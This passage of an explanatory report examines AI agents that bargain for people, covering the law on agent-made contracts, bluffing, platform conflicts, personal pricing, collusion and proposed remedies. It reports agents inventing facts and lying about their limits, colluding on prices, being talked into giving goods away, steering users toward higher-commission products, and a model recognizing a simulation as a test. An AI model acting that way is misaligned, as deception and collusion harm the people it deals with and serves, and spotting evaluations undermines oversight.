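The supply-chain negotiations provide some evidence for gains like this. Flagship models captured about eight percentage points more of the surplus than older models did. On a contract with a $960 surplus, that is about $76, far more than a model costs to run. But agents that already capture 99% of the surplus have almost no value left to create, so any further spending can only change the split.

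How much people will spend on AI agents depends on whether spending more keeps getting them better results. Shahidi and colleagues point out that the best human agents are expensive partly because they are scarce, while anyone can copy software. That should keep the price of AI agents low. But if an agent bargains better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes, and the arms race would be worst in the largest deals.

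Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) suggests that owners have a reason to pay for better models. Employees sent agents to trade books for them, and the company re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, 201 people took part. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless and half to care about others' results as well. The ruthless agents did only 0.02 better on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus had six times that effect.

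Anthropic reports that these markets fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners, rather than because of how they haggled. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked pairs of books the way its owner did 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A longer interview might therefore have helped the group more than tougher bargaining, since people can get books they like without anyone else losing out.

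### Who has to honor a bad deal

In the United States, a person whose agent agrees to a poor price will probably have to pay it. Forty-nine of the 50 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Under the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. New York has its own statute, which gives electronic records the same force as other records, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

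FPF explains that the model act's exception for errors lets people cancel a transaction if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, even their own, and that companies can't remove this right in their terms of service. This gives companies a reason to have their shopping agents ask for confirmation before buying.

The exception fits slips such as ordering 100 chairs instead of 10. An agent that pays $95 for a bicycle when the seller would have taken $50 has bargained badly, but a court might not count that as an error. So the rule is little help to the people in Project Deal who had weaker agents and didn't notice their losses.

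Agency law, which governs people who act for others, protects clients more when they bargain through a person than through a program. If a human agent agrees to pay more than the client allowed, the client may still have to honor the deal because the seller reasonably believed the agent had authority. But the client can then sue the agent for the loss. A client can't sue a program, which the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats as a tool of the person who uses it.

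The client could try to sue the company that supplied the program. Such companies often disclaim liability, but FPF notes that courts may refuse to enforce a disclaimer that places all of it on the user. Lawyers are also debating whether the fiduciary duties that human agents owe, such as loyalty, should apply here.

UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, takes much the same approach in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the General Assembly endorsed in December 2024. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Article 7 makes the person who uses a system answerable for its actions, and an unexpected outcome alone does not remove that responsibility. Article 8 prevents the other side from relying on actions that the user could not reasonably have expected, if it knew or should have known that the user did not expect them.

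That distinction would matter in the case of Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, although a model law has no force until a country enacts it. The reporters who talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5 could hardly claim they thought the owner wanted this, whereas the shopper who haggled down the price of a mattress could say the shop wanted to give discounts, because it had set up a bot to offer them.

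Without such a rule, even an absurd price can be binding. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a trading program on a cryptocurrency exchange sold at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the exchange, which then reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that the exchange had no right to reverse them. The majority considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, not what anyone knew when the trades took place. That test suits a program with fixed rules but is much harder to apply to a language model, whose developer has no particular deal in mind.

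In the European Union, the remedies for a bad deal made by an agent depend mostly on each country's contract law. A consumer who buys online from a business usually has 14 days to withdraw, which would let them undo many bad purchases, but a private seller or a company has no such right. Shahidi and colleagues point to the EU's new product liability directive, which covers software. But the directive compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone whose agent merely overpaid.

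The European Law Institute (ELI), an association of legal scholars and practitioners, has proposed rules for digital assistants that make deals for consumers. Its members adopted the rules in April 2025 (ELI, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025), but they are not law. Suppliers would have to let consumers confirm a deal or object to it, and the rules would limit when an assistant's actions count as the consumer's own (ELI, *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*). For deals between companies, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft standard terms, which the institute had not adopted as of May 2026.

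### How far an agent may bluff

The law allows human negotiators to mislead each other about some things. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but under an official comment, estimates of price and statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't fall into that category. A lawyer who says "my client won't go above $70" when the client would pay $100 is usually within the rules.

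Inventing facts is riskier. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corporation* (1952), a tenant claimed to have accepted a higher rent because the landlord falsely said someone else had offered $10,000 a year. The highest court in Massachusetts allowed the tenant to sue for deceit.

AI agents tell lies on both sides of this line. The trained buyer that falsely said it could go no higher was bluffing about its limit. The soda price that Claude Opus 5.5 made up looks more like the landlord's invented offer. PieArena's judge counted both kinds, so its lie rates don't show how many would be unlawful.

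An agent's owner may not know that the agent has lied. Fraud usually requires someone to know that a statement was false, so it is awkward to apply to software. But under ordinary American contract law, a party can often cancel a deal if a material misstatement led it to agree, even an innocent one. The other side could therefore cancel a deal even if the owner never asked the agent to lie.

People may also use agents to avoid lying themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about three-quarters were honest when they had to write rules for a machine to follow. Only 12–16% were honest when they could instead set the machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

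In the dice-rolling experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who delegated with a vague goal could profit from a lie without asking for one. "Get me the best price you can" is a similarly vague goal. The study also found that language models carried out plainly dishonest instructions more often than human helpers did. But delegation might add less dishonesty to bargaining than it did to the dice task, because many people already exaggerate when they haggle.

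The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic, looking for a standard, was asking law firms how they pursue a client's interests while keeping the outcome reasonable. The report relies on unnamed people, and Colliander's summary of it says that Anthropic declined to comment. One idea was to have users sign a document, similar to a power of attorney, setting out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The company was also considering how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid".

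A signed document would make it harder for owners to say they didn't know how their agents behaved, but it wouldn't protect the person an agent bargains with, who never sees it.

Lawyers' rules would let an agent bluff about its limit. A stricter rule could forbid all false statements, but an honest agent might then lose to a dishonest one. That loss might be small, since agents that lied more did only slightly better in PieArena's multi-issue deals, although nobody has a similar estimate for price haggling. An honest agent can also keep its limit private by declining to answer. The agents that gave away their owners' limits failed to do this, although it is simpler than bluffing.

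California already forbids misleading people about whether they are dealing with a bot in order to sell them something, and the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI unless that is obvious. Since people offer less to opponents labeled as AI, such rules may cost the agents' owners money. But that is a poor reason to let an agent hide what it is, because it would be deceiving people to get better offers.

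### Whose agent it is

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that a person brings to a platform from one the platform provides, which they compare to a bowling alley's rented shoes. A platform's agent is easy to use and has better access to the platform's data. But it may steer its user toward whatever earns the platform most, and the platform has no incentive to have it mention a better price elsewhere.

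An agent could recommend a $54 kettle over an equally good $50 one because the platform earns a $6 commission on the first and only $1 on the second. The shopper would lose $4 without noticing. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out that users can't tell whether an agent has such an incentive. FPF notes that an agent's provider may break US antitrust and consumer protection law if it charges sellers for listings or favors its own goods.

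The conflict would be worse if one platform bargained for both sides, because it would know both limits. In the bicycle sale, it could charge the buyer $90, pay the seller $50 and keep $40 of the $60, and each would think they had done reasonably well. Uber already sets both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay. Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, cites an Oxford study of 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers, which found that Uber's share rose from about 25% to 29% after it changed its pricing algorithm in 2023. Uber said it did not recognize the figures.

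People can avoid a platform's agent only if the platform lets other agents in. Perplexity's Comet browser can shop for its users. Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Comet entered Amazon's store without permission while posing as an ordinary browser. A federal judge blocked Comet, but in August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out that order. It reasoned that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers", because the agent acts only on the user's instructions. Manchon reports that the case continues.

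The ruling helps people who want to bring their own agents, but it concerns access to computers and imposes no duty to deal, so Amazon could still refuse to bargain with an agent. The reasoning may also hurt users later, since a court that treats an agent's visit as the user's own could also hold the user to the agent's bad deals.

Zach Shefska of CarEdge told Kern that a dealer who gives written prices to human shoppers should need a strong operational or security reason to withhold them from an authorized agent. He would not require every business to negotiate with every agent. Open access would benefit his company directly. He also expects that dealers who refuse to deal with agents will lose customers to those who don't, which is plausible for cars but less so for a platform with few rivals. Merchants' own rules for software access are becoming the de facto regulation of this market,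 according to Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction*.

### Personal prices

A seller who knows the most each buyer would pay can charge each a different price. Suppose an item costs $40 to make, and one buyer would pay up to $100 for it and another up to $60. With a single price, the seller does best to charge $100 and sell one, for a profit of $60. If the seller charges each buyer the most they would pay, it sells two and earns $80. The total gain rises by a third, and the seller keeps all of it.

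Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make this easier, because people will tell a trusted agent a great deal about what they want. They also expect agents to withhold some of that information to get better prices, but so far many agents have been bad at withholding it.

The best-known recent test found that prices varied between shoppers but did not find that they were personalized. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers buy the same groceries through Instacart, and a dozen eggs at one Safeway cost them between $3.99 and $4.79. Instacart said it varied the prices at random without using personal data, and it ended its price tests within two weeks, according to Manchon.

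Regulators have started to respond. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported in January 2025 that companies can use details such as a shopper's location and browsing history to set individual prices. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to tell shoppers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but the notice doesn't show what anyone else paid. In the EU, the debate over a planned Digital Fairness Act includes personalization. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the expected date for the Commission's proposal.

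### Collusion between agents

Sellers' agents may also learn not to compete with one another. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge above competitive prices without communicating, and they punished any rival that cut its price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found similar behavior in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, and also found that small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices.

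Agents that can talk to each other may also collude openly. The models in Vending-Bench Arena proposed minimum prices to their rivals, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion among Claude agents in the company's own experiments. These simulations and tests show that agents can collude, but not how often they do in markets with many sellers, new entrants and customers who can walk away.

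American authorities have a clear position on companies that agree to use the same software. The FTC titled a March 2024 post *Price fixing by algorithm is still price fixing*. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, and landlords who used it. Manchon reports that a settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage from feeding its models competitors' current nonpublic data or training them on active leases.

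Programs that learn to keep prices high without any agreement are a harder case. The main American law against price fixing, the Sherman Act, requires an agreement between companies, and two companies that each tell an agent to maximize profit haven't made one. A regulator could instead ban certain kinds of software, but ordinary competition also involves watching and responding to rivals' prices, so a ban might prohibit legitimate agents too.

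### Whether fairness survives

People bring habits of fairness to bargaining, such as offering an even split and rejecting insulting offers. Bargaining often with machines could weaken these habits. People who learn that a machine always gives in might push other people harder, and those who deal only with machines that bargain hard might stop making fair offers.

Some evidence supports the first step. In the Osaka study, people made clearly lower offers to the model than to each other, but only in the later rounds. Customers of Anthropic's AI shopkeeper kept asking for discounts once they found that it would grant them.

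Whether bargaining with machines changes how people treat each other is conjecture. Qian and colleagues never mixed people with machines in their chip game, so it can't show whether one's style of trading changes the other's. The nearest evidence comes from games between people. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Peysakhovich and Rand put some players in an environment that rewarded cooperation and others in one that rewarded selfishness, and the first group was more generous to strangers afterwards. Habits can therefore carry over from one game to another in the laboratory. They may carry over less from games with machines, since people already treat machines differently.

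Delegation may weaken fairness more directly, without first changing people's habits. In the Camry experiment, agents reached even splits much less often than people who bargained for themselves.

Researchers could test whether bargaining with machines changes how people treat each other by having people play 50 rounds against a machine that bargains softly, a machine that bargains hard, or a person, and then one round against a stranger. If the three groups treated the stranger alike, there would be much less reason to worry that it does.

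### Proposed remedies

Requiring a person's approval would stop some bad deals, and the European Law Institute's rules build on this idea. But approval takes up some of the time that automated bargaining was meant to save. If each side of the sofa delivery spends a minute checking the change, at 50 cents a minute, they still gain $6.80 between them, but a deal worth 80 cents would no longer be worth making. The institute's alternative, in which the deal goes ahead unless the consumer objects, takes less time but offers less protection to people who don't read their messages. Neither version helps someone who can't tell a good price from a bad one.

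Another proposal is to treat agents like professionals. Colliander reports that the Project Swap researchers compared AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must look for the best available price and pass licensing exams. The researchers suggested that agents might need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. But a broker's price is easy to check because shares have public quotes, which used bicycles don't. A developer could also train an agent to pass the exam, and Claude Fable 5.2 has already recognized one business simulation as a test.

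FPF suggests logging what an agent decided, when and why, which would make disputes easier to settle. The logs would help a user prove that an agent ignored its instructions, but they would also contain the user's limit, which the user would not want a supplier to see before their next negotiation.

Shahidi and colleagues call for rules that require platforms to stay compatible with outside agents and prevent platforms from excluding them. The main objection, which they also raise, is that a platform may invest less in its data if outside agents can use it for free. They suggest that platforms could charge for access, which would also discourage agents from flooding sellers with offers. But the fees have to be small, because a $10 fee would wipe out most of the small deals that justify using agents. A dominant platform could also set the fee high enough to keep rivals out. Fradkin, one of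 the co-authors, works for Amazon, which has an interest in how this question is settled.

Some writers propose a free basic agent for everyone, to help people who can't afford a good one. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT competition, told the Financial Times that powerful models could give bargaining skill to people who never had a representative, but could also widen the gap if mainly the rich get the strongest agents. How well a free agent would work depends on whether extra computing power soon stops improving results, which is also the open question about the arms race. If it does, a basic agent will do nearly as well as an expensive one; otherwise, people using the free agent will keep losing to people who pay for a better one.
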